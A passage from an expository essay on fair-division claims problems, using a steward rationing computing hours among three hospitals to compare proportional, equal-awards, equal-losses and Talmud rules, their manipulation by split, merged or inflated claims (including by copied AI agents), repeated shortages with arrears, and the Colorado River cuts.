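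The axiom's best defence is that a rule which responds to absolute size needs a threshold, such as 3 litres or 50 hours, and somebody has to choose it because the claims and the endowment don't determine it. Human bodily needs set a fairly clear threshold for water, but nothing similar does for computing time, and a steward that picked its own threshold could favour whichever hospital it liked. I would therefore accept scale invariance for the hospitals unless they had agreed on a minimum beforehand. In taxation, people set such thresholds all the time, and Schlegel notes that most tax schedules in use are not scale invariant.

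A rule can build in a minimum by guaranteeing everyone a fixed amount, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and dividing the rest in proportion to what remains of the claims. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* studies rules of this form and interprets the guaranteed amount as subsistence, such as a minimum number of calories. With a guarantee of 50 hours, the hospitals get about 78, 133 and 189 of the 400 hours. If the claims were only 10, 20 and 30 and the supply 40, the supply could not cover the guarantee, and the rule would divide it equally, with no one getting more than their claim, for awards of 10, 15 and 15.

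These rules satisfy composition down but not composition up, although the paper says they satisfy both. In the paper's own example, two people claim 50 and 100, and the guarantee is 25. Dividing 100 all at once gives them 37½ and 62½. If the first 50 arrives alone, each person gets 25. When the other 50 arrives, the rule guarantees each of them 25 again, so they end with 50 each. To avoid this, the steward has to remember that it has already handed out the guarantee, because a list of remaining claims doesn't contain that information.

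### What remains without scale invariance

In 2006 the economist Christopher Chambers conjectured that scale invariance was unnecessary, and that the theorem's other axioms would leave the same three rules. Schlegel refuted this in 2026, using proof ideas that came from AI models. Without scale invariance, the three rules turn out to be members of one continuous family. Each member has a number θ, and its awards satisfy

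φ(xᵢ) = λ·φ(cᵢ), where φ(x) = (e^(θx) − 1)/θ,

with φ(x) = x when θ is 0. As usual, the steward sets λ so that the awards add up to the endowment. When θ is 0 this is the proportional rule. As θ falls without limit the awards approach equal awards, and as it rises without limit they approach equal losses. Here are the awards for the hospitals and for the same problem at a tenth of the size, with θ measured per hour:

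| θ | 400 hours, claims of 100, 200, 300 | 40 hours, claims of 10, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ (equal awards) | 100, 150, 150 | 10, 15, 15 |
| −0.01 | 81, 141, 178 | 6.8, 13.4, 19.8 |
| 0 (proportional) | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | 6⅔, 13⅓, 20 |
| 0.01 | 53, 129, 218 | 6.5, 13.3, 20.2 |
| ∞ (equal losses) | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | 3⅓, 13⅓, 23⅓ |

Schlegel came to the question through an automated system that divides losses. When a trader on a futures exchange cannot cover a large loss, the exchange shrinks the positions of traders on the winning side, and software decides by how much. Here, a lower θ puts more of the reduction on the riskiest positions. The axioms do not determine θ, so the exchange has to choose it according to how much risk it will tolerate.

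This family of rules does not help much with survival. In the right-hand column, the rules with θ at −0.01 and 0.01 are both close to proportional, and they would come closer if the amounts shrank further. Rules with a positive θ become more equal as the amounts shrink, but never more equal than proportional shares, which were too unequal to keep everyone alive on 12 litres. Rules with a negative θ are more equal than proportional shares, but this difference fades as the amounts shrink. In the water example, shares should be proportional when there is plenty and more equal than that when amounts are dangerously small. Schlegel's theorem implies that no rule with that pattern can satisfy equal treatment of equals, consistency and both composition axioms. A steward must therefore give up either one of these axioms or the pattern itself, and in the second case settle for equal awards at every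 scale.

Composition up seems the best property to give up, since the steward can compensate by recording which guarantees it has met. The remaining properties still constrain the choice of rule considerably. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency*, recount a theorem by Chambers and Moreno-Ternero on the rules that satisfy composition down, continuity, equal treatment of equals and consistency. These include rules with a poverty line set from outside the problem.

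The proportional rule has one advantage over its two rivals. It is the only self-dual member of Schlegel's family, and a self-dual rule that satisfies one composition axiom also satisfies the other. A steward that accepts equal treatment of equals, consistency, composition down and self-duality must therefore divide proportionally, whether or not it accepts scale invariance. But Hospital A would reject self-duality if it believed that its first hours mattered more than C's last ones, and the theorem doesn't show that A is wrong. The theorem gives the steward a reason to drop the Talmud rule if its announcements will bind anyone, but it doesn't rule out A's proposal or C's. Before the steward announces its first division, it should at least tell the hospitals whether the promises or the announced awards will count if the supply changes again.

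## False, split and merged claims

The steward has so far worked from honest claims of 100, 200 and 300 hours, each listed once under its hospital's name. But the awards depend on the list of claims, so a hospital can try to improve its award by changing the list. It might exaggerate its claim. Or it might report the right total but change the number of claimants, by splitting its claim among several names or merging it with another hospital's. Some rules resist one of these tactics but fail badly against the other.

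### Splitting and merging

Suppose 200 hours remain and the steward uses equal awards, so each hospital gets 66⅔. Hospital C then sets up three research units, and each claims 100 of C's 300 promised hours. The steward now has five claimants and gives each 40 hours, so C's units get 120 in total. Hospitals A and B drop to 40 each, although C has not misstated what it is owed.

Under equal losses, claimants gain by merging. When A and B claim separately, A gets nothing and B gets 50 of the 200 hours. If they form a consortium with one claim of 300, equal to C's, the consortium gets 100. They gain because each claimant bears the same loss under this rule, and the consortium counts as one claimant instead of two.

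People can often split or merge claims legally. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, describes a married couple who present themselves as a single creditor and a bank that transfers parts of its claim to subsidiaries. Some settings allow only merging or only splitting. For instance, a married couple can file a joint tax return, but a single taxpayer cannot split into two.

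The table shows what happens with 200 hours.

| Rule | C alone | C as three claimants | A and B separately, in total | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 66⅔ | 120 | 133⅓ | 100 |
| Equal losses | 150 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Talmud | 75 | 120 | 125 | 100 |
| Random arrival | 83⅓ | 105 | 116⅔ | 100 |

The Talmud rule rewards splitting here because 200 hours is less than half the total claimed, and in that range the rule uses equal awards. With 400 hours it rewards merging instead, because A and B get a combined 175 hours if they claim separately and 200 if they merge.

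De Frutos found a simple test for parametric rules, which set everyone's award with a single parameter. The test uses the curve of award against claim size when that parameter is fixed. If the curve is concave, so that each further hour of claim adds no more to the award than the one before, claimants never gain by merging. If it is convex, they never gain by splitting. Equal awards grants the first hours of every claim in full and the later ones not at all, so a claimant can gain by splitting a claim into several, each with its own first hours. Equal losses grants nothing for the first hours of each claim, so claimants can gain by merging their claims and losing those hours only once. A rule resists merging exactly when its dual resists splitting. By this test, the rules in Schlegel's family between equal awards and proportional shares resist merging, and those between proportional shares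 and equal losses resist splitting. A parametric rule resists both only if its curve is a straight line, which makes it the proportional rule.

### Why only proportional shares resist both

The proportional rule is the only rule that resists both splitting and merging. O'Neill proved the first version of this theorem in 1982, with three further assumptions: equal claims get equal awards, the awards are continuous at one or more points, and adding a claimant who is owed nothing changes nobody else's award. De Frutos showed that the theorem holds without these three assumptions, provided that no award is negative, the awards add up to the endowment, and claimants can always find new names to split under.

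An example with 400 hours shows how the proof works. If B and C merged, a rule that resists both tricks would give them the same total as before, so A's award would not change either. A's award can therefore depend only on its own claim, the total of the claims and the endowment. Splitting every claim into 100-hour pieces gives A one piece, B two and C three, and cannot change what any hospital gets. The rule must also give the six pieces equal amounts, because if it favoured certain names, a claimant could gain by splitting its claim under those names. Each piece gets 66⅔ hours, so the hospitals get 66⅔, 133⅓ and 200. When claims do not divide into equal pieces, the proof bounds each claim between two fractions of the total and brings those fractions closer together.

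Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, weaken the assumptions again. Their proof needs only three potential claimants, where earlier proofs needed infinitely many. The rule has to resist only splits and mergers that involve two claimants at a time. They also replace the requirement that no award be negative with a milder condition that rules out only very erratic awards. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, consider only splits and mergers among identical claimants. Resistance to these is enough to single out the proportional rule when all claims are positive rational numbers. For other claims, they add either continuity or claims monotonicity.

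Claimants can also profit by transferring part of a claim, without changing the number of claimants. With 400 hours under equal awards, A gets 100 and B and C get 150 each. If C quietly transfers 50 hours of its claim to A, the claims become 150, 200 and 250, and every hospital gets 133⅓. A and C now have 266⅔ hours between them instead of 250, which they can share as they like, and B loses 16⅔. Ju and colleagues prove that with three or more claimants, the proportional rule is the only one that prevents pairs from gaining this way, among rules that divide the whole endowment, give nothing for a claim of zero and make no award negative. A steward that uses equal awards therefore has to check for transfers as well as count the claimants.

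These theorems assume that the claimants owe each other nothing. Suppose Hospital B has promised some of its own hours to a clinic. It could move that debt to a new unit that owns no hours, and the clinic would get nothing. Csóka and Herings (2021), in *An Axiomatization of the Proportional Rule in Financial Networks*, show that no reasonable rule resists every split and merger when debts form a network like this. They note that the law forbids a debtor in insolvency proceedings from shedding its debts in this way. If the steward allows only splits into identical parts, each with the same share of what the original owned and owed, the proportional rule still resists them, and it is again the only rule that does so while meeting a few standard conditions.

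### Exaggerated claims

The proportional rule does much worse when hospitals can misstate how much they are owed. If Hospital A reports 200 hours instead of 100 and the steward believes it, A's share of the 400 available hours rises from 66⅔ to 114.3, which is more than it was promised. B loses 19 hours and C loses 28.6. The theorems on splitting and merging do not apply here because splitting and merging leave the total of the claims at 600 hours, while A's lie raises it to 700.

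If B and C double their claims too, all three hospitals return to the awards they would get from honest claims, but the steward's records are now wrong and each hospital has a reason to inflate its claim again. Retailers similarly order more than they need when a supplier runs short. Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, strengthens a condition from supply chain research that discourages these inflated orders. Together with some familiar axioms, the stronger condition leads to a weighted form of equal awards.

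Equal losses and the Talmud rule also reward A's lie. If the steward could not check claims at all, the choice among these rules might not matter. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* describes a 2012 result by Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus, in which claimants can state any claim up to a common limit. The result covers every rule that divides the whole endowment, treats equal claims equally and never gives a larger claim less than a smaller one. In every equilibrium without randomisation, each claimant receives an equal share of the endowment, or the limit if that is smaller. With 400 hours and a limit of 300, each hospital would get 133⅓ hours under any of these rules. A would get 33⅓ hours more than it was promised, and C would get less than half its claim.

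### When nobody wants more than they can use

Unlike the other rules, equal awards gives claimants no reason to lie if they have no use for more than their true claim. A could get more than its 100 hours by reporting 200, but if its study takes only 100 hours, it would have no use for the extra time. B and C each get 150 hours and would like more, but exaggerating wouldn't help them. If B reported 500 hours instead of 200, the steward would still give it 150, because raising a claim that is already above the common level doesn't change that level. If B reported less than 150, it would get less.

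Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studied this situation in general. Each person has one ideal amount, and likes an amount less the further it falls below the ideal or rises above it. The uniform rule gives

- xᵢ = min(pᵢ, λ) if the ideal amounts pᵢ add up to more than the endowment;
- xᵢ = max(pᵢ, λ) if they add up to less and somebody has to take the rest, as with night shifts on a ward.

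The first line is the equal-awards rule with ideal amounts in place of claims. Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only one that is efficient, ignores people's names and never lets anyone gain by misreporting what they want. A division is efficient if no other would suit somebody better and nobody worse. Sprumont's proof allowed for every continuous single-peaked preference, and *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) extended the theorem to discontinuous ones. According to *More on the Uniform Allocation Rule* (de Frutos and Massó, 1995), the rule also gives the most equal efficient division by the Lorenz test, which supports its fairness even if nobody would lie.

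Engineers call this division max-min fairness. They raise everyone's share together, as Maimonides did for creditors, except that in a network a share also stops rising when it reaches a full link. Nobody can then get more without taking from someone who has the same amount or less. Data networks have used this standard for decades because a router cannot measure how much capacity a connection needs. If it serves the waiting connections in turn, a sender that floods the link mostly lengthens its own queue, and a small sender still gets through. Schedulers for shared computing clusters similarly give each user or project an equal share and pass on whatever one leaves unused to the others.

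The protection depends on extra hours being useless to whoever gets them. If Hospital A can sell its spare hours or save them for next year, it wants as many as possible and gains by reporting 200. *Strategy-Proof Sharing* (Mizukami, Saijo and Wakayama, 2003) shows that when everyone prefers more to less, a rule resists lying only if no one can change their own share by changing what they announce. An equal split is the only such rule that treats people symmetrically. The steward would have to give each hospital 133⅓ of the 400 hours, including A, which is owed only 100. Whoever runs the cluster therefore has a reason to forbid resale if they want honest requests, even though trade would otherwise help the hospitals use the hours well.

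Work that can only be done in fixed amounts causes another difficulty. Suppose Hospital B can run a small simulation in 100 hours or a large one in 200, and has to pay for any hours it gets in between. It then prefers 100 hours to 150, although 150 is closer to its ideal of 200. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, allow any preference that has a single best amount. They find that efficiency then conflicts with preventing lies, even if the rule has to prevent only obvious opportunities to lie. They get many workable rules by replacing efficiency with the weaker requirement that everyone gets their ideal amount whenever those amounts add up exactly to the supply.

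There is also a gap between Sprumont's problem and the steward's. An ideal amount is something a person wants, and nobody in that model is owed anything. Hospital C would still object that equal awards ignores the size of its promise. A weighted version can meet this objection by giving each hospital

xᵢ = min(rᵢ, λ·wᵢ),

where rᵢ is what it says it can use, up to its claim, and wᵢ is a weight the steward has fixed in advance. If the weights are 1, 2 and 3, after the original promises, the result for 400 hours is the proportional division. A gains nothing by exaggerating its needs, because its weight stays at 1. If C admits that it can use only 150 hours, the other 250 go to A and B as 83⅓ and 166⅔. Many cluster schedulers use weights in this way. The steward still has to verify the weights, but it can do that once, before there is a shortage.

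### Making false claims costly

Courts keep creditors honest by demanding evidence and punishing fraud, rather than relying on the division rule. This makes both true and false claims more expensive. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, published in November 2026, adds both costs to the standard model. A claimant may report any amount up to the endowment. It pays p_T for each true unit of its claim and p_F for each false unit, where p_F is at least as large as p_T. The claimant aims to maximize its award minus these costs.

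Whether a hospital reports honestly depends on the marginal gain, the amount by which its award rises for each extra unit claimed. A hospital will leave out some of its real claim if the cost of proving a true hour, p_T, is more than the hour adds to the award, and it will invent hours if the cost of a false one, p_F, is less than it adds. A rule makes honest reporting the best choice in every possible problem exactly when p_T is no larger than the rule's smallest marginal gain and p_F is no smaller than its largest.

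With 400 hours and proportional shares, claiming one more hour gains A about 33 minutes, B 27 and C 20. If documenting a true hour took effort worth 25 minutes of computing time, C would understate its claim. If documenting a false hour took effort worth 30 minutes, A would exaggerate. Values of 15 minutes for a true hour and 40 for a false one would keep all three honest. But with other claims and endowments, the marginal gain can be arbitrarily close to zero or to a full hour. So a pair of values works for every problem only if documenting a true hour takes no effort and documenting a false one takes effort worth at least an hour. The same is true of equal awards. With three or more claimants, equal losses also requires that documenting a true hour take no effort.

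This objection to the proportional rule is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns costs that someone must set without knowing what the claims will be. Understatement also may not always do harm. Under equal awards, B could report 150 hours instead of 200 and still get 150 of the 400, with less paperwork. This would hurt B later if repairs restored the supply and the steward's records showed that B was owed only 150.

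Among rules whose awards vary smoothly, apart from a finite number of kinks, the one that tolerates the widest range of proof costs belongs to the same family as the Talmud rule. For two claimants it is the garment principle, under which each extra hour claimed is worth half an hour. For n claimants it switches method at one nth of each claim, where the Talmud rule switches at half. No claim in the model exceeds the endowment, so there is always enough to give everyone one nth of their claim, and the rule divides the rest by equal losses. It keeps claimants honest as long as a true unit costs at most 1/n to prove and a false one costs at least 1 − 1/n. For three hospitals, these limits are 20 and 40 minutes per hour claimed.

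Hospital A might object to this rule because it divides the 400 hours by equal losses, exactly as C proposed. The range of workable proof costs also shrinks as claimants join. With twenty claimants, a true hour can cost at most 3 minutes to prove and a false one must cost at least 57. Honest claimants bear the cost of proof even when nobody lies. At 20 minutes an hour, proving 600 hours of valid claims would cost the equivalent of 200 hours, half the supply. Tougher checks on false claims tend to raise that cost. The paper proves that its preferred rule keeps the cost as low as any rule can while still ensuring honesty.

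The results assume that no claim exceeds the supply, so they no longer apply to the hospitals when the supply falls to 200 hours and C has a valid claim of 300. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne acknowledge that ordinary debts can exceed the estate. They also assume that costs rise in proportion to the claim, which leaves out fixed filing fees and lawyers who take a share of the award. Their model keeps the number of claimants fixed, and the preferred rule does not protect the steward from mergers. If A and B merged, it would give them 200 of the 400 hours instead of the combined 166⅔ they would get separately.

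### When the claimants are AI agents

A steward that counts each AI agent as a claimant may soon have far more claimants than there are people behind them. Someone who runs an agent can copy it in seconds, whereas a bank that wants to pose as three creditors has to set up three companies. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to bargain with each other for their users, for example when two assistants try to book the same room, and perhaps to buy computing budgets with their own currencies.

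Equal awards is then a very bad choice. If C divides its 300-hour promise among n agents while A and B send one each, C's agents collect 200·n/(n + 2) of the 200 hours. Ten agents get 167 hours. Ninety-eight agents get 196, leaving 2 hours each for A and B. Computer-security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and a mild version occurs in networks that use max-min fairness. If a router divides a link equally among connections, a download program can get a larger share by opening several at once.

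Proportional shares give C's ninety-eight agents the same 100 hours that one agent would get, provided the agents divide the promise between them. But a promise can be as easy to copy as an agent. If three agents each present the full 300 hours and the steward accepts all three claims, the total rises to 1,200 and C gets 150 of the 200 hours. To apply the proportional rule, the steward therefore needs a ledger that counts every promised hour once. It can more easily keep one if it issued the promises itself. It can then give time to whichever agent holds each promised hour without finding out who controls that agent.

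The ledger does not help when only the claimants know how much they can use. Equal awards gives them no reason to exaggerate, provided they can't sell what they don't use, but the steward has to know which agents belong to the same institution. It could then divide the hours among the hospitals and let each hospital's agents share what it gets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that others can check, as a basis for trust between agents. A certificate naming the institution behind each agent would let the steward group them, but someone would still have to decide whether C's three research units are one institution or three.

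The equal-losses rule removes the incentive to copy, since the more C divides its claim, the fewer hours it gets. But agents may find it as easy to pool their claims as to copy themselves, and the steward would then have the same problem it had with the consortium of A and B, but with many more members.

The choice between proportional shares and equal awards depends partly on whether the steward can verify amounts or identities more reliably. If it can verify neither, an applicant can invent both the claim and the claimant, and no division rule will help until the steward finds something harder to fake, such as a deposit. The steward can verify both for the three hospitals, which are well known and whose promises are on file. As long as it does, the risk of cheating gives it little reason to prefer A's proposal, C's or the proportional division.

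## Shortages that never end

So far, the hospitals have faced single shortages, with at most one correction afterwards. Now suppose that nobody repairs the cluster. It permanently produces 200 hours a year, and every January Hospital A gains a new claim to 100 hours, B to 200 and C to 300. The steward adds any hours a hospital is still owed from earlier years to its new claim.

### The same 200 hours every year

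Under equal losses, the hospitals get 0, 50 and 150 hours in the first year, which leaves them 100, 150 and 150 hours short. These shortfalls carry over, so their claims in the second year are 200, 350 and 450 hours, which exceed the supply by 800. B and C lose 300 each, A loses its whole 200, and the awards are again 0, 50 and 150. In year t, A's accumulated claim is 100t hours and the common loss is 150t. A gets nothing unless its claim exceeds the common loss, and the gap grows by 50 hours every year. After ten years, A has received none of its 1,000 promised hours, and C has received 1,500 of its 3,000.

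The earlier defence of equal losses was that A loses fewer hours than B or C. That is still true after ten years, when A has lost 1,000 hours and the others 1,500 each. But a hospital that can postpone its work or borrow time elsewhere for one year probably can't do so for ten.

The other two rules also repeat their first division. Proportional shares leave 66⅔, 133⅓ and 200 hours unmet, so the next year's claims are 166⅔, 333⅓ and 500. These are still in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, so the hospitals get 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 again. Equal awards gives each hospital 66⅔ hours every year because no claim ever falls below that. Since all three rules are scale invariant, pooling the ten years into one problem, with 2,000 hours and claims of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, would produce the same totals, so repetition doesn't make the division any more even.

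The Talmud rule's awards do change. In the first year the hospitals get 50, 75 and 75 hours, because the rule limits A to half its claim of 100. Arrears raise A's claim to 150 in the second year, which raises the limit to 75, and from then on each hospital gets 66⅔ hours. In a permanent shortage with arrears, the Talmud rule ends up dividing the supply equally.

### When supply varies

Memory matters for more of the rules when the supply varies from year to year. The table shows a year with 400 hours that follows a year with 200.

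| Rule | 400 hours, ignoring last year | 400 hours, with arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 |
| Equal awards | 100, 150, 150 | 133⅓, 133⅓, 133⅓ |
| Equal losses | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | 0, 150, 250 |
| Talmud | 50, 125, 225 | 75, 162½, 162½ |

Under equal awards, A gets this year's 100 hours plus the 33⅓ it missed last year. Under equal losses, A gets fewer hours with arrears than without them, even though it got nothing last year, because it carries forward 100 missed hours while B and C carry forward 150 each. Arrears favour the claimant who lost the most hours, who may not be the one who received the fewest.

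The proportional row doesn't change because last year's losses were in the same ratio as the promises. It would change if the steward had used another rule last year. Suppose it used equal losses, then switched to proportional shares because A complained. The accumulated claims are 200, 350 and 450, so the 400 hours divide into 80, 140 and 180. A recovers 13⅓ of the 100 hours it missed.

### Arrears and baselines

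Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues study problems of this kind. Their model takes a list of earlier claims and awards as given, whatever rule produced them, and divides the present supply in three steps. The steward adds every past loss to the present claim, applies an ordinary rule to the totals, and then caps each award at the present claim and shares out any excess. Writing c̃ for the accumulated claims and R for the ordinary rule, each claimant gets

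xᵢ = min(cᵢ, Rᵢ(c̃, E) + λ),

where λ is an equal top-up that makes the awards add up to the endowment. If 550 hours were available after the year of equal losses, proportional shares of the accumulated claims would be 110, 192½ and 247½. A can't receive more than this year's 100, so B and C get 5 extra hours each and end with 197½ and 252½.

It may surprise the hospitals that their arrears never shrink, because the cap limits each award to the present year's claim. Arrears only affect how future hours are divided, though after many bad years they can affect the division far more than the current promises do. A hospital that expects to get its missing hours back needs a method without the cap, like the one in the table.

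The method keeps several properties of the rule it starts from, including equal treatment of claimants with the same history, scale invariance and the guarantee that nobody loses when supply grows. It doesn't always preserve consistency, self-duality, claims monotonicity, population monotonicity or either composition axiom. This weakens the earlier case for proportional shares, which relied on several of the properties that can be lost.

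In one of the paper's examples, a new arrival increases the amount someone else receives. Two people claim 2 and 15 units out of 15, with arrears of 1 and 20, and get about 1.2 and 13.8. A third person then joins who claims only 1 unit but has arrears of 100. Because of those arrears, the second step assigns the third person almost 11 units. The cap frees nearly 10 of them for the top-up, which is shared equally, so the first person now receives the full 2 units.

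Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that only their method, the equal top-up, satisfies two principles: claimants who remain short must get the same top-up, and a claimant whose claim the top-up meets in full must not get a larger one than those still short. A steward that cares more about consistency could give up the first principle and award min(cᵢ, λ·c̃ᵢ). This is Wintein and Heilmann's formula for claims of unequal strength, with past losses used as the measure of strength. It is consistent, and no newcomer can raise anyone's award. From 550 hours it gives about 100, 197 and 253, so the hospitals lose very little from the change in this case.

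Past awards can also increase a claimant's current share. *Baseline Rationing* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2011) gives each claimant a baseline, such as past water consumption or a historical emission allowance. The steward first grants everyone their baseline, up to their claim, and divides what remains by an ordinary rule. If the supply can't cover the baselines, the steward divides the shortfall among the claimants. Suppose last year's awards of 0, 50 and 150 hours serve as the hospitals' baselines. Granting them uses 200 of the 400 hours and leaves unmet claims of 100, 150 and 150. Dividing the other 200 hours in proportion to those claims brings the awards to 50, 125 and 225.

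The same history and rule therefore give A 80 hours if past awards count as something already received, and 50 if they count as something to protect. A would get 66⅔ if past awards didn't count at all. People build their lives and equipment around what they had last year, which is a good reason to use baselines to avoid sudden cuts. But in a shortage that never ends, baselines also preserve any unfairness in the first division. Hougaard and colleagues prove that baselines keep consistency, though people with equal claims may get different awards.

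Other models use different information about the past. *Aggregator operators for dynamic rationing* (Moreno-Ternero and Vidal-Puga, 2021) summarises each claimant's past awards in an index, such as an average or the award from one chosen period. *An egalitarian approach for the adjudication of conflicting claims* (Izquierdo and Rafels, 2024) equalises gains or losses from a reference point. A reference point of zero produces equal awards, and one equal to the full claims produces equal losses. If last year's awards of 0, 50 and 150 hours were the reference point, every hospital would gain 66⅔ hours when the supply rose to 400.

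*Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) covers goods that come in whole units and counts what people already have from any source. Its method lets the worst-off take turns choosing, and others join once those ahead of them in the queue have caught up. One example is a health charity in India that can call only some new mothers each week and wants to reach those who engage least with its programme. The method suits a steward that aims at equal outcomes, but it suits the hospitals less well because a hospital that bought its own computer would lose part of what the steward owes it.

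### Claims that nobody can pay in full

The hospitals' backlog grows by 400 hours a year under every rule. After ten years it totals 4,000 hours, or twenty years of the cluster's output. Even if engineers then raised the supply to 700 hours a year, 100 more than the hours newly promised each year, clearing the backlog would take forty years.

The steward could keep the arrears on its books anyway. They show who has borne the shortage, which would be useful if supply recovered or if the hospitals wanted to take turns bearing it. But a hospital that expects to receive all the hours it is owed will plan badly, and any error or exaggeration in an old claim keeps affecting new awards.

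Scaling the promises down to 200 hours a year would end the formal shortage, but somebody would still have to settle the dispute over how to scale them. Proportional cuts would leave each hospital a third of its annual claim, whereas equal losses would eliminate A's. If the supply later rose to 400, nobody would have a claim to the additional hours. It would be better to promise each hospital a fixed share of whatever the cluster produces instead of a number of hours. The hospitals would then argue about the shares once, and the steward would not need to reopen the contracts whenever supply changed.

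Whether old arrears should lapse depends on what the hours were for. Money repaid ten years late is usually just as useful to the creditor, apart from interest and inflation. But an hour that Hospital A needed last March to set a patient's drug dose is no use for that now. If the hours were for a long study of old records, the study may still be worth finishing.

Expiry is dangerous because a steward can erase a claim, such as Hospital A's, just by leaving it unmet until the time limit passes. So the hospitals should know the limit before the shortage begins, and the steward shouldn't be able to shorten it. Expiry also doesn't help A under equal losses. If unmet hours expire after five years, A still gets nothing, because its claim stops growing at 500 hours while the common loss stops at 750.

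### Newcomers and future people

Hospital D joins after ten years with a valid promise of 200 hours a year. If the steward ignores arrears and uses proportional shares, D gets 50 of the year's 200 hours. If it counts the arrears from ten years of proportional shares, the four accumulated claims total 4,800 hours and D gets 8⅓. D does far worse if the steward has equalized losses for those ten years. The common loss is then 1,650 hours in the year D arrives, and the gap between that loss and D's accumulated claim shrinks by only 50 hours a year, so D would wait thirty years for its first hour.

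D can fairly object that it had no part in those ten years. One answer is to divide the old losses only among the hospitals that share that history. The steward would first divide the 200 hours by current claims, giving D 50, and then use arrears to divide only the other 150 among A, B and C. Those three could reply that D knew about the shortage when it signed, and that somebody should have stopped issuing promises. That complaint is better directed at whoever made the promise to D. If the steward can issue promises, each new one takes hours from people who already hold promises.

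People who don't exist yet raise a different difficulty, which depends on whether the resource renews itself. The cluster produces another 200 hours each year, so a steward can deal with future hospitals when they arrive. But if the hospitals shared a fixed stock of 2,000 prepaid hours, there would be no shortage in the first year. The steward could grant all 600 hours claimed in each of the first three years, which would leave 200 hours for everyone afterwards.

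Adding future claimants to the list doesn't work well, since nobody knows how many there will be. With 600 hours of claims a year, proportional division would meet a third of each claim if the steward counted ten years of claims and a thirtieth if it counted a hundred. As the steward counts more years, everyone's share approaches zero, including the shares of the future people it meant to protect. It seems better to protect them by limiting how much is available each year. A limit of 200 hours a year makes the stock last ten years, and the steward can then divide each year's hours by whichever rule it likes. Someone still has to decide how long the stock must last, and the people most affected can't take part in that decision.

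### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies seven US states and Mexico. A 1922 compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres) to the four states of the Upper Basin and the same amount to Arizona, California and Nevada in the Lower Basin. A treaty later promised Mexico 1.5 million, which brought the total to 16.5 million. Since 2000 the river has carried roughly 12 million a year. Water stored in reservoirs masked the gap for a long time, as the prepaid hours would.

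In August 2026 the US Interior Department (2026) issued Colorado River operating rules for 2027 and 2028 within a ten-year framework. The river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, had just reached record lows. The three Lower Basin states must cut their combined use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year (Wallace, *New Colorado River rules require Lower Basin cutbacks*, 2026). Arizona must cut 760,000 acre-feet, about 27% of its supply (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026), and California and Nevada must together cut the other 490,000. The government had proposed a harsher worst case in July (ABC News, *Federal government orders steep Colorado River water cuts*, 2026).

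The Lower Basin states are entitled to fixed amounts each year: 2.8 million acre-feet for Arizona, 4.4 million for California and 0.3 million for Nevada. The table shows how four rules would divide the same cut, in thousands of acre-feet.

| Rule | Arizona | California | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 467 | 733 | 50 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Equal losses | 475 | 475 | 300 |
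| Talmud | 550 | 550 | 150 |

Arizona's actual cut is larger than under any of them because Western water law generally satisfies older rights first, and in 1968 Arizona accepted a low rank for its main canal to get federal approval. Strict seniority could put nearly the whole 1.25 million on Arizona. Its 760,000 lies between that and its proportional share, so the federal rules follow seniority only in part. One advantage of seniority is that Arizona knew the terms when it built the canal. But a ranking that people accepted for occasional droughts is much harsher in a permanent one, because the same claimant comes last every year.

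Under the federal plan, the Upper Basin's cuts are voluntary (Bolster, 2026, *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*). *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that the government imposed the plan to break a years-long deadlock. Opponents can now challenge it in court (KUNC, 2026, *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*). The Upper Basin states have long argued that they use much less than their 7.5 million acre-feet and already go short when mountain streams run low. Their dispute with the Lower Basin is partly about whether an entitlement that a state has never fully used should count in full.

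The river's rules also limit how much past years count toward later ones. The compact forbids the Upper Basin to deplete the flow to the Lower Basin below 75 million acre-feet in any ten consecutive years, so a wet year helps offset dry ones for a decade and then stops counting. Lower Basin shortages don't carry forward at all, so a cut to Arizona's supply gives it no claim to extra water later. Some of the basin's thirty tribes have rights that no court or settlement has yet quantified. Many of the tribes' rights date from the creation of their reservations and are older than most of the states' uses, so a steward that ranked claims by when they entered its records would wrongly treat these tribes as newcomers.

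### The carbon budget

The carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. *The global carbon budget* (Gimenez-Gomez, Teixido-Figueras and Vilella, 2016) treats the budget for about 2°C as an endowment and countries' claims on it as a claims problem. Work of this kind has estimated the claims from projected emissions, including the most carbon-intensive projections, assuming that each country would ask for as much as it could. This makes the problem easy to calculate, but a forecast of a country's emissions is closer to what the country wants and doesn't show what it is entitled to. A country could also raise its claim by planning more coal plants.

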